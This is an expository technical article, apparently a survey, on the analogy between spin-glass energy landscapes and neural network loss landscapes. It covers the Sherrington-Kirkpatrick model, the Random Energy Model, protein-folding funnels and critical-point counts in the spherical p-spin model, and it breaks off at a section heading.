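# The spin-glass analogy for neural network loss landscapes

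## What spin glasses are and why they were compared with neural networks

A spin glass is a disordered magnet. Its atoms act on one another in conflicting ways, so its energy has a very large number of separate low points. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples. According to the spin-glass analogy, a large network's loss resembles a spin glass's energy in that it has very many low points, almost all of them nearly as good as the best one. Physicists applied spin-glass methods to neural networks in the 1980s. From 2014 on, machine learning researchers used solvable spin-glass models to explain why large networks train so reliably.

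### Repeated training runs end at similar losses

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current weights and takes a small step that way. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates this direction from a small batch of examples at each step. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, descent would reach the bottom from any starting point. But the loss of a network with more than one layer is not convex, so descent could stop in a poor local minimum, and different random starts could lead to minima with different losses.

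According to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015), training small networks was so unreliable in the late 1980s and early 1990s that multilayer networks got a bad reputation, and part of the field moved to methods with convex losses. Researchers who later trained larger networks found that repeated runs gave very similar performance.

The same regularity appears in current language models. Two runs of one model can differ only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-weight model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs when both seeds changed, and almost as much when only the initial weights (0.0076) or only the data order (0.0072) changed. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model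 Pretraining* (2026), the loss curves of a 124-million-weight model differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016 on average from one seed to another. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 new runs at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found that training dynamics were highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers.

The outliers can have much higher loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs of one small language model with an ordinary recipe. Five ended at a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so the five best runs have losses near 2.95, within 0.04 of one another, and the worst run's loss is about 0.7 higher.

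None of these runs necessarily ended at a minimum. The eight just described made a single pass over their text and then stopped, whether or not the loss was still falling. Similar losses also don't imply similar networks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models' predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. Only the larger models' predictions converged again, late in training.

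### A landscape with two weights

The loss landscape is the training loss regarded as a height over the space of all weight settings. A network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. Let it multiply its input $x$ by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and let the only training example have input 1 and correct output 1. With squared error the loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

A critical point is a point where the slope is zero in every direction. Here the two slopes are $2(w_1w_2-1)w_2$ and $2(w_1w_2-1)w_1$. Both are zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$, a curve with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The loss on that curve is zero, so each of its points is a global minimum, a point with the lowest loss anywhere. (A local minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss.) Both slopes are also zero at the origin, where the loss is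 1.

To see what kind of point the origin is, one needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. At the origin it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-2$ and $+2$. The surface curves downward if both weights grow together and upward if one grows while the other shrinks. A critical point of this mixed kind is a saddle. Its index, the number of directions along which the function curves downward, is 1. At the minimum $(1,1)$ the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero belongs to a flat direction, which runs along the curve of minima.

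There are two branches because flipping the sign of both weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Any path between the branches, such as one from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, must climb because $w_1$ has to pass through zero, where the loss is 1 for any $w_2$. The barrier between two minima is the smallest rise in loss needed to get from one to the other. It equals 1 here, and it is zero between two points on the same branch.

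The loss of a network with a million weights is a function of a million variables, so its landscape can't be drawn in full, and its Hessian has a million eigenvalues at each critical point. Physicists had already encountered functions with that many variables when studying magnets.

### Frustration and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

*They found hidden patterns in the climate and in other complex phenomena* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular background to Giorgio Parisi's Nobel Prize in Physics, illustrates spin glasses with an alloy in which a few iron atoms are scattered at random through copper. Each iron atom behaves like a small magnet, or spin. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways.

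Suppose three spins can each be up ($+1$) or down ($-1$), and each pair has lower energy when its two spins are opposite. At least two of the three spins must match, so at least one pair is always violated. If each satisfied pair contributes $-1$ to the energy and each violated pair contributes $+1$, the lowest possible total is $-1$ instead of $-3$, and six of the eight possible arrangements reach it. Physicists call this conflict frustration. It occurs in any triangle where an odd number of pairs favour opposite directions. If a coin toss decides each pair's preference, half of all triangles are frustrated on average.

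Such alloys puzzled experimenters in the early 1970s, and, as Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, recounts, theorists had to invent new models for them. In 1975 Edwards and Anderson put spins on a grid with random interactions between neighbours. In the same year Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (1975), in *Solvable model of a spin-glass*, let every spin interact with every other. Their model is less realistic and much easier to analyse. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, write its energy, which physicists also call the Hamiltonian, as

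$$E_J(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j ,$$

where each of the $N$ spins $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each coupling $J_{ij}$ is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. The variance shrinks with $N$ so that the energy per spin settles to a fixed size in large systems.

The disorder in a spin glass is its couplings, random coefficients that take their values when the sample forms and stay fixed while the spins change. At temperature $T$, a configuration of spins with energy $E$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so a hot system moves almost freely among configurations, while a very cold one stays near its ground state, the configuration with the lowest energy. The overlap $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i s'_i$ measures how similar two configurations are. It is 1 if they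 are identical and 0 if they agree on half their spins, as unrelated ones do.

Parisi solved the model in 1979 with methods that mathematicians took more than twenty years to justify. In the resulting picture, the configurations at low temperature fall into many groups, or valleys, and a large system does not pass from one to another.

Addario-Berry, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, calculated the expected number of local minima, the configurations whose energy no single spin flip can lower. This number grows like $e^{0.199N}$, where $N$ is the number of spins, so a thousand spins have about $10^{86}$ local minima. Almost all of them have an energy per spin close to $-0.506$, while the ground state lies at about $-0.763$. Since a random configuration has energy near zero, a typical local minimum is about two thirds of the way down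 to the ground state. Addario-Berry and colleagues call this fairly close, but it would be a poor model of networks whose training runs agree to within a hundredth. They also caution that a search that lowers the energy one spin flip at a time may not end at a typical minimum.

### The dictionary

In a spin glass, the couplings between spins stay fixed while the spins tend to change in ways that lower the energy. Training a neural network is similar in that the data stay fixed while the weights change to lower the loss. The analogy therefore matches couplings with data, spins with weights, and energy with loss.

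| Spin glass | Neural network |
|---|---|
| spins | weights |
| random couplings (disorder) | training data |
| energy | training loss |
| ground state | weights with the lowest possible loss |
| overlap of two configurations | similarity of two trained sets of weights |
| sudden cooling from a high temperature | training from random initial weights |

A hot system is in a random configuration, much like a network before training. If the temperature drops at once to zero, the system can only make moves that lower its energy, so it settles into a nearby local minimum. Gradient descent similarly moves a network's weights to lower the loss, though the random choice of batches adds some noise, which loosely resembles a small remaining temperature. Slow cooling gives a system time to climb out of poor minima. In 1983 Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi used this idea in simulated annealing, an optimisation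 method that lowers an artificial temperature step by step.

The dictionary pairs up quantities but does not determine the shape of the loss. Any function with random coefficients fits it, including one shaped like a single smooth bowl. Early work on neural networks includes an example of this bowl-shaped case.

### From Hopfield networks to deep networks

When physicists first treated neural networks as spin glasses, they used a different dictionary from the one above. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which $N$ neurons, each firing or silent, act on one another until the activity stops changing. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns it can store. The spins are the neurons' activities, and the couplings come from the patterns to be remembered, by the rule $J_{ij}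 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$, where $\xi_i^\mu$ is the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. The network can recall up to about $0.138N$ random patterns, and at that limit 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Above roughly $0.05N$ patterns, spin-glass states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy than the memories. Recall still works because barriers that grow in proportion to $N$ surround each memory. This energy landscape is defined over the neurons' activities, with the weights fixed, so its barriers don't show whether training can find good weights.

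In papers of 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner reversed the arrangement. She held the patterns fixed and asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would store them. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, explains that the couplings become the moving variables, the patterns become the disorder, and the energy counts the patterns that the network gets wrong. The problem splits into one problem per neuron. A neuron with $N$ incoming weights must give the right sign on each of $p$ random patterns, and each pattern rules out half of the weight space. If the weights are real numbers with a fixed total length, the remaining settings form one convex region, so a mixture of any two error-free settings, once rescaled, is also error-free. Such settings exist for up to $2N$ random patterns, and simple algorithms known since the 1960s find them. The patterns frustrate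 one another, in Mézard's term, but there are no barriers between solutions. The same mapping to spin glasses applies if the weights are restricted to $+1$ and $-1$, but the problem becomes so much harder that in 1989 the neuron's capacity was still unknown.

In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues gave experimental evidence that critical points of a deep network's loss resemble those of random functions in many dimensions, where a critical point far above the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle. In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions they call "possibly unrealistic", the loss of a multilayer network becomes the energy of the spherical p-spin model, a random polynomial of degree $p$ on a high-dimensional sphere. The model's variables change continuously, as weights do, so it has a Hessian, unlike the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, whose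 spins are only up or down.

### Three separate claims

The analogy in this form combines three claims: there are many minima, they are almost equally good, and barriers separate them. A landscape can have any one of these properties without the others.

In spin-glass theory, a landscape has "many" critical points when their number grows exponentially with the size of the system. The complexity, which is the logarithm of that number divided by the dimension, then stays above zero as the system grows. The figure of 0.199 for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is the same measure applied to minima under single spin flips. A large number of minima does not by itself explain why training runs end at similar losses, because runs on a landscape with $10^{86}$ minima at all heights would end at all heights.

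Near-equality among the minima would explain the agreement. In the strict version, nearly every minimum is near-global, meaning that its energy per dimension equals the ground state's in the limit of large systems. Typical minima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model are not near-global in this sense. Choromanska and colleagues rely on a weaker version, in which the minima of a large network all lie in a band of low loss just above the global minimum. They add that a network at the global minimum often overfits, meaning that it does worse on new data.

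They state that the barrier between an ordinary minimum and the global one grows in proportion to the size of the system, and that crossing it takes exponentially long. The Random Energy Model, in which every configuration has an independent random energy, is the extreme case. In the two-weight network, by contrast, infinitely many minima have exactly the same loss, and a flat path joins any two on the same branch. Training runs from different seeds would reach similar losses on either kind of landscape, so testing for barriers requires searching for low-loss paths between the trained networks.

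## The Random Energy Model and its many isolated minima

Flipping one spin in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model changes only the energy terms that contain that spin, so neighbouring configurations have similar energies. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, discarded this similarity by giving every configuration an independent random energy, which made the model exactly solvable. This model has far more local minima than the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and high barriers surround the lowest ones, but almost all of its minima have energies far above the lowest energy.

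### Definition and ground state

A system of $N$ spins has $2^N$ configurations. In the Random Energy Model (REM), the energy $E$ of each one is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $N/2$:

$$P(E) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi N}}\, e^{-E^2/N}.$$

The model's disorder is the list of $2^N$ energies, with no couplings. In a large Sherrington-Kirkpatrick system, a single configuration's energy has the same Gaussian distribution, because it is a sum of about $N^2/2$ couplings of variance $1/N$. The REM leaves out only the correlations between the energies of different configurations. Derrida called this a crude approximation, though it gave the ground-state energies of spin glasses on ordinary lattices to within 10%.

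Let $e = E/N$ be the energy per spin. The expected number of configurations near $e$ is $2^N$ times the probability of that energy. Apart from factors that matter little in large systems, this is

$$2^N e^{-Ne^2} = e^{N(\ln 2 - e^2)}.$$

If $e^2$ is less than $\ln 2$, the exponent is positive and the expected number is enormous. If $e^2$ is greater, the expected number shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, shows why the average can be trusted in both cases. An expected number such as $10^{-20}$ means that almost no sample has such a configuration. Where the expected number is huge, the independent draws average out, so the actual number is almost the same in every sample. The ground state therefore lies at $e = -\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx -0.833$, somewhat below the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick value of $-0.763$.

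Small systems fall short of this limit. With 20 spins there are 1,048,576 energies with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the lowest is around $-15.4$ on average, or $-0.77$ per spin.

### Freezing

At temperature $T$, the weight $e^{-E/T}$ of each configuration times the number of configurations gives the total weight at energy $e$ per spin:

$$e^{N(\ln 2 - e^2 - e/T)}.$$

Lower-energy configurations each have more weight but are fewer in number. The exponent is largest at $e = -1/(2T)$, so a large system has almost exactly that energy. At $T = 1$ the energy is $-0.5$, and the probability is spread over about $e^{0.443N}$ configurations.

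As the temperature falls, the energy falls with it until it reaches $-\sqrt{\ln 2}$, where the supply of configurations runs out. This happens at

$$T_c = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\ln 2}} \approx 0.60.$$

Below $T_c$ the system is frozen, and further cooling can't lower its energy per spin. The probability is spread over exponentially many configurations above $T_c$, but according to *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012), only a finite number have an appreciable share below it, however large $N$ is, and only the ground state does at zero temperature.

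Freezing is a property of equilibrium, the probabilities a system would settle into given unlimited time. How long the system takes to reach its frozen configurations depends on where they lie relative to the others.

### Counting the minima

A configuration has $N$ neighbours that differ from it in one spin. The $N+1$ energies are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The configuration is therefore a local minimum with probability $1/(N+1)$, and the expected number of minima is

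$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}.$$

For 20 spins that is 1,048,576 divided by 21, or about 49,900 minima.

*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) credits this count to the biologists Kauffman and Levin, who published it in 1987 in their work on evolution. There, a genetic sequence corresponds to the configuration, and fitness corresponds to the energy with its sign reversed. The variance given in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) implies that the number for 20 spins has a standard deviation of only about 150 across samples. The complexity is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the highest possible for a system with $2^N$ configurations, compared with 0.199 for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

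Pahujani and Krug use this result to settle an old dispute in biology. Ronald Fisher argued that peaks should be very rare in high dimensions, because a peak must be higher than its surroundings in every dimension. Sewall Wright expected many peaks. In this model both were right, because as the dimension grows, the fraction of configurations that are peaks tends to zero while the number of peaks grows exponentially. Similarly, a neural network's loss landscape can have a great many minima even if almost every critical point is a saddle.

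We also can't infer the quality of the minima from their number. *The Statistics of the Number of Minima in a Random Energy Landscape* points out that this number is the same for every continuous distribution of energies, because it depends only on the order of the energies.

### Most minima are poor, and the good ones are far apart

The energy of a typical minimum is the lowest of $N+1$ draws, about $-\sqrt{N \ln N}$ for large $N$. Its magnitude grows more slowly than $N$, so the energy per spin tends to zero, as it does for a configuration picked at random. The averages in the table are calculated from the normal distribution.

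| Number of spins | Energy per spin of an average local minimum | Energy per spin of the ground state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $-0.30$ | $-0.77$ |
| 1,000 | $-0.07$ | $-0.83$ |
| 1,000,000 | $-0.003$ | $-0.83$ |

Kauffman called this effect the "complexity catastrophe", as Peliti reports in the 1995 lectures *Fitness landscapes and evolution*. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, by contrast, a typical minimum is about two thirds of the way down to the ground state at any large size.

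The REM has good minima. With 1,000 spins, about $10^{55}$ configurations have an energy per spin below $-0.75$, and practically all of them are minima because their neighbours have energies per spin near zero. But there are about $10^{298}$ minima in total, so only about one in $10^{243}$ has an energy that low.

A configuration's energy is independent of its position. The second-lowest configuration is equally likely to be any configuration other than the ground state, so the two typically have an overlap near 0. With 20 spins, the lowest of the ground state's 20 neighbours has an average energy of about $-5.9$, so a path out of the ground state at $-15.4$ must climb about 9.5 in its first step. In large systems the climb is about $0.83N$. Baity-Jesi, Biroli and Cammarota (2017), in *Activated Aging Dynamics and Effective Trap Model Description*, compare the landscape to a golf course,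 level almost everywhere with isolated deep holes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses*, listed every barrier by computer in samples of up to 20 spins. They estimate that the model's equilibration time grows exponentially with $N$.

The REM therefore supports two of the three claims in the spin-glass analogy. It has many minima separated by barriers, but the minima are not almost equally good.

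### Finding the ground state takes exhaustive search

Suppose a search tries random single-spin flips and keeps only those that lower the energy. Each accepted flip leads to a random energy below the current one, and lower-energy neighbours soon run out. According to *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (2014), the search stops after about $\ln N + 0.1$ accepted flips on average, which is 3 flips for 20 spins, 7 for a thousand and 14 for a million. Searches from different starting points all end with an energy per spin near zero. Repeated runs on large networks also give similar results, but that similarity does not by itself establish that the runs reached good minima.

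In *Random Costs in Combinatorial Optimization*, Mertens calls finding the lowest number in a list of independent random numbers the random cost problem. Because the numbers are independent, reading some of them gives no hint about where the lowest is. No method does better than looking up entries at random, and the only way to be sure of finding the lowest is to read the whole list. For 1,000 spins, the list has about $10^{301}$ entries.

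Mertens shows that a practical problem, dividing a set of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible, behaves much like the Random Energy Model. If the numbers have enough digits, the smallest differences between the sums follow the same statistics as the lowest entries in a list of independent random costs. The best heuristic known when he wrote found divisions far worse than the optimum. However, the proof that exhaustive search is necessary covers only the list, because an algorithm for the division problem can also use the original numbers.

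A network whose loss had the structure of the REM could not be trained. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. Changing any one weight would replace the loss with an unrelated value, so earlier changes would not help in choosing the next one. Training would stop after about seven successful changes, with a loss hardly better than at the start. Real networks have continuous weights, and small enough changes to them barely affect the loss. The closest real case is a single neuron with weights of $+1$ or $-1$, whose error-free settings can be isolated from one another.

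### The funnel in protein folding

Protein folding poses the same puzzle. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one particular shape, its native state. The chain has an enormous number of possible shapes, and if their energies were independent, it could find the native state only by trying them all. Yet proteins fold quickly. To explain this, Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed a model in the late 1980s that starts from random energies like Derrida's and adds a bias towards the native state.

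*The Energy Landscapes of Repeat-Containing Proteins* describes their principle of minimal frustration, under which a protein's energy falls by more than chance would produce as its shape becomes more like the native one. The landscape then resembles a rough funnel.

In the REM, we can calculate how strong such a bias must be by choosing a target configuration and letting each spin lower the energy by $h$ if it matches the target and raise it by $h$ if it does not. Configurations unrelated to the target match it in about half their spins, so the bias cancels and the lowest energy among them stays near $-0.833N$. The target has an energy of about $-hN$, so it lies below every unrelated configuration if $h$ is greater than 0.833.

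But giving the target a low energy is not enough to guide a search to it. Flipping one spin towards the target lowers the average energy by only $2h$, while the random part of the energy typically changes by about $\sqrt{N}$. With 1,000 spins and $h = 1$, the average falls by 2 while the random part changes by about 32, so the energy change from a single flip hardly shows whether it moved towards the target. A funnel also needs similar configurations to have similar energies. *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations* describes protein folding as movement over a landscape that is both biased and correlated, with weak traps that hold the protein only temporarily.

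Biologists study a version in which the random part stays the same size as $N$ grows. *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) explains that without the random part, the landscape is smooth, with a single peak, and every direct route to it leads uphill all the way. *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* finds that with both parts present, the number of peaks still grows like $2^N/N$, up to a constant factor, so a funnel can contain exponentially many minima.

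Several researchers have suggested that network landscapes have funnels too. According to *Knowledge as a Breaking of Ergodicity* (2024), machine learning probably works well only if the data allow a landscape with one funnel or a modest number of them. The data scientist Charles Martin, in *Why Does Deep Learning Not Have a Local Minimum?*, connects funnels in protein folding with the spherical p-spin model. That model has an "entropy crisis", in which the supply of configurations runs out, as it does in the REM at $T_c$. He conjectures that overtrained deep networks reach a similar crisis and end in sharp valleys, but the article does not test this by measuring a network's landscape.

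Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, trained very small networks to predict which of four shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into. They searched for as many minima of the loss as they could find, and found 162 for a network with three hidden units (28 weights) and 19,045 for one with six (52 weights). The minima with low loss classified the examples much as the global minimum did, while those with higher loss disagreed with it more. So the low minima in these networks have something in common, unlike those in the REM. But networks this small are a weak guide to networks with millions of weights.

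### The p-spin model with many spins per term

Similar configurations can also have similar energies without any bias towards a target. This is the case in the p-spin model, in which each term of the energy multiplies $p$ spins by a random coupling:

$$E(s) = -\sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_p} J_{i_1 \dots i_p}\, s_{i_1} \cdots s_{i_p}.$$

With $p = 1$ each spin has its own preferred direction and there is only one minimum. With $p = 2$ the model is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Derrida scaled the couplings so that every configuration's energy has variance $N/2$ for any $p$. Peliti gives $q^p$ as the correlation between the energies of two configurations with overlap $q$.

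Two configurations that differ in 5% of their spins have an overlap of 0.9. The correlation between their energies is 0.81 for $p = 2$, 0.73 for $p = 3$, 0.35 for $p = 10$ and about 0.00003 for $p = 100$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the correlation between the energies of any two configurations whose overlap lies strictly between $-1$ and 1 goes to zero, and the model becomes the REM.

*The random energy model in a magnetic field and joint source-channel coding* (2008) requires $N$ to go to infinity before $p$, so $p$ is always much smaller than $N$. Two configurations that differ in one spin have an overlap of $1 - 2/N$, so for any fixed $p$ their energies have a correlation close to 1 in a large system. A flip typically changes the energy by about $\sqrt{2p}$. For $p = 3$ and 1,000 spins that is about 2.4, compared with about 32 in the REM. A search by single flips can therefore make many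 small improvements instead of stopping after seven steps, as in the REM.

The deep-learning papers of 2014 and 2015 relied on correlated landscapes of this kind. Choromanska and colleagues used a finite $p$, and the random functions that Dauphin and colleagues used for comparison also vary smoothly. The claim that almost all minima lie in a narrow band of low loss comes from the model with finite $p$ and is false in the REM.

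## Counting the minima of the spherical p-spin model

In 1992 Crisanti and Sommers introduced the spherical p-spin model, a version of the p-spin model with continuous variables. Mathematicians can calculate how many critical points it has at each energy and how many downward directions each one has. If $p$ is small, almost all its minima lie in a narrow band just above the ground state, and this band widens as $p$ grows.

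### The model

A configuration is a list of $N$ real numbers $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$ whose squares add up to $N$, in other words a point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt N$. Its energy is

$$H(\sigma) = N^{-(p-1)/2} \sum_{a_1} \cdots \sum_{a_p} J_{a_1 \dots a_p} \prod_{k=1}^{p} \sigma_{a_k},$$

where each of the indices $a_1, \dots, a_p$ runs from 1 to $N$ and each coupling $J$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With $p = 3$ and $N = 1{,}000$ there are a billion couplings, one for every ordered triple of coordinates. The sphere keeps the energy bounded. Without it, doubling every coordinate would multiply a negative energy by $2^p$, and there would be no lowest value.

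The energies of two configurations with overlap $R$ have covariance $N R^p$. A single configuration's energy therefore has variance $N$, and configurations with overlap 0 have independent energies. Because the covariance depends only on the overlap, the landscape has the same statistics around every point of the sphere.

### Two spins per term

For $p = 2$, the energy is a quadratic form, and its critical points on the sphere lie along the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix made from the couplings. The line along each of the $N$ eigenvectors meets the sphere at two opposite points, so there are exactly $2N$ critical points. The energy per dimension at each point is the corresponding eigenvalue.

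The two points on the lowest eigenvector are the ground states. The two on the next eigenvector have one downward direction, towards the lowest eigenvector, the next two have two, and so on up to the maxima. In dimension 1,000, this nonconvex landscape has 2,000 critical points, of which only two are minima, and both are global.

The barrier between the two minima is also low relative to $N$. A path from one to the other can pass through the eigenvector with the second-lowest eigenvalue, so it climbs only $N$ times the difference between the two lowest eigenvalues. That difference shrinks like $N^{-2/3}$, so the climb per dimension goes to zero as $N$ grows.

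With three or more spins per term there is no such shortcut, and the number of critical points grows exponentially with $N$.

### The Kac-Rice formula

To find the expected number of critical points of a random function of one variable, we can cut the line into tiny intervals of width $dx$. An interval contains a critical point if the slope at its centre is smaller in size than the curvature times $dx/2$, because the curvature then brings the slope to zero within the interval. The probability of this is the probability density of the slope at zero, times the average size of the curvature, times $dx$. Adding up these probabilities over all the intervals gives the expected number of critical points.

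In many dimensions the gradient replaces the slope, and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces the size of the curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of critical points}] = \int \phi_\sigma(0)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\det \nabla^2 H(\sigma)| \;\Big|\; \nabla H(\sigma) = 0\Big]\, d\sigma,$$

where $\phi_\sigma(0)$ is the density of the gradient at zero. This is the Kac-Rice formula. To count only the critical points with a given energy or index, one averages over those alone.

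The absolute value of the Hessian determinant makes the calculation hard, but *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking* (Kent-Dobias, 2026) explains that the count is useless if it is dropped. Without it, critical points with an even index count as $+1$ and those with an odd index as $-1$. On a closed surface, the total is then a constant that depends only on the surface's topology. For an ordinary sphere it is 2, however many critical points the function has.

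Fyodorov (2004), in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes*, found a way to keep the absolute value of the Hessian determinant for random functions with the same statistics in every direction. He showed that the average of this absolute value is proportional to the eigenvalue density of a random matrix with one extra row and column, which was already known exactly. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, then counted the critical points by energy and index. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved the corresponding results for the spherical p-spin model.

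Two properties of the model simplify the formula. All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so the integral is the sphere's area times the integrand's value at any one point. The gradient at a point is also independent of the energy and the Hessian there. The remaining step is to find the distribution of the Hessian.

### Why high critical points are saddles

The Hessian on the sphere has a random part and a part that depends only on the energy. The random part consists of the polynomial's ordinary second derivatives in directions tangent to the sphere. These form a symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent draws from a bell curve. When such a matrix is large, a histogram of its eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle. Here the semicircle is centred on zero and has radius $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$, so half the eigenvalues are negative.

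The other part comes from the curvature of the sphere. A step along the sphere bends slightly towards the centre compared with a straight step. Each term of the energy has $p$ factors, so moving towards the centre shrinks the energy towards zero, which is a rise if the energy is negative. Let $u = H/N$ be the energy per dimension. The bending then adds the same curvature, $-pu$, in every direction:

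$$\nabla^2 H = (\text{random symmetric matrix}) - p\,u\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The lower the energy, the further the whole semicircle shifts to the right. It lies entirely above zero once $-pu$ exceeds $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$, that is, once $u$ is below $-E_\infty$, where

$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}.$$

The threshold energy per dimension is $-E_\infty$, which is $-1.633$ for $p = 3$. Physics papers often set the energy variance to $N/2$ instead of $N$, which divides all energies by $\sqrt 2$. In those units, used in *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape* (2024), this threshold is $-1.155$.

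The area of the semicircle to the left of zero gives the share of directions that curve downward. For $p = 3$ the shares are as follows.

| Energy per dimension | Share of directions that curve downward | Number in dimension 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 50% | 500 |
| $-1$ | 13.6% | 136 |
| $-1.6$ | 0.17% | 2 |
| $-1.633$ | 0% | 0 |

Exceptions to this rule are extremely rare. Bray and Dean, who studied random functions on flat space instead of a sphere, call the semicircle "stiff" because critical points whose eigenvalues have a different distribution are rarer by a factor of about $e^{-cN^2}$ for some constant $c$, while the total number of critical points grows only exponentially in $N$. If the semicircle were not shifted, the probability that all of the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive would also be about $e^{-cN^2}$, and large landscapes would have practically no minima.

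### The threshold and the layers below it

Auffinger and colleagues proved that the expected number of critical points with energy per dimension below $u$ grows like $e^{N\Theta_p(u)}$. For negative $u$ the complexity is

$$\Theta_p(u) = \frac12 \ln(p-1) - \frac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2 - I_1(u),$$

where $I_1(u)$ is zero above the threshold and, below it,

$$I_1(u) = \frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty} \sqrt{z^2 - E_\infty^2}\; dz .$$

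For all positive $u$ the complexity is $\frac12\ln(p-1)$, which is also the complexity of all critical points together. Below the threshold, the complexity of critical points with a fixed index $k$ is

$$\Theta_{k,p}(u) = \Theta_p(u) - k\,I_1(u).$$

Above the threshold it keeps the value it has there, $\frac12 \ln(p-1) - \frac{p-2}{p}$.

The exponent for index $k$ contains $k+1$ copies of $I_1$, including the one already in $\Theta_p$. The factor $k+1$ comes from an identity at the centre of the proof. At a critical point, the $N-1$ eigenvalues of the Hessian's random part, together with the energy in suitable units, form a set of $N$ numbers. Apart from an explicit weight, these numbers have the same distribution as the eigenvalues of an $N \times N$ random symmetric matrix. At a critical point of index $k$, the energy is the $(k+1)$-th smallest of them. If the energy is below the threshold,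 it lies outside the semicircle, and so do the $k$ numbers below it. Each eigenvalue that far out contributes a factor of $e^{-N I_1(u)}$, so a minimum has one such factor and a saddle of index 1 has two.

Above the threshold, $\Theta_{k,p}$ is constant because raising $u$ adds practically no critical points of index $k$. The probability that even one exists with energy per dimension a fixed amount above the threshold is at most of order $e^{-cN^2}$, so with high probability all minima lie below the threshold or very close to it.

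Below the threshold the critical points form layers. Let $-E_k$ be the energy per dimension at which the complexity of index $k$ reaches zero. Critical points of index $k$ or higher practically never occur below $-E_k$. The level $-E_0$ is the ground-state energy per dimension. Between $-E_0$ and $-E_1$ there are only minima, between $-E_1$ and $-E_2$ there are minima and saddles of index 1, and so on. For $p = 3$ the formulas give these levels:

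| Index | Lowest energy per dimension at which it occurs |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-1.6570$ |
| 1 | $-1.6529$ |
| 2 | $-1.6503$ |
| 10 | $-1.6426$ |
| limit as the index grows | $-1.6330$ |

Minima still outnumber saddles in the layers that contain both. At $-1.645$, halfway up the band, the complexity is 0.0071 for minima and 0.0059 for saddles of index 1. In dimension one million, there are therefore about $e^{1190}$ times as many minima as saddles of index 1 at that energy. At the threshold, minima and saddles of every fixed index have the same complexity.

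### How many minima and how good they are

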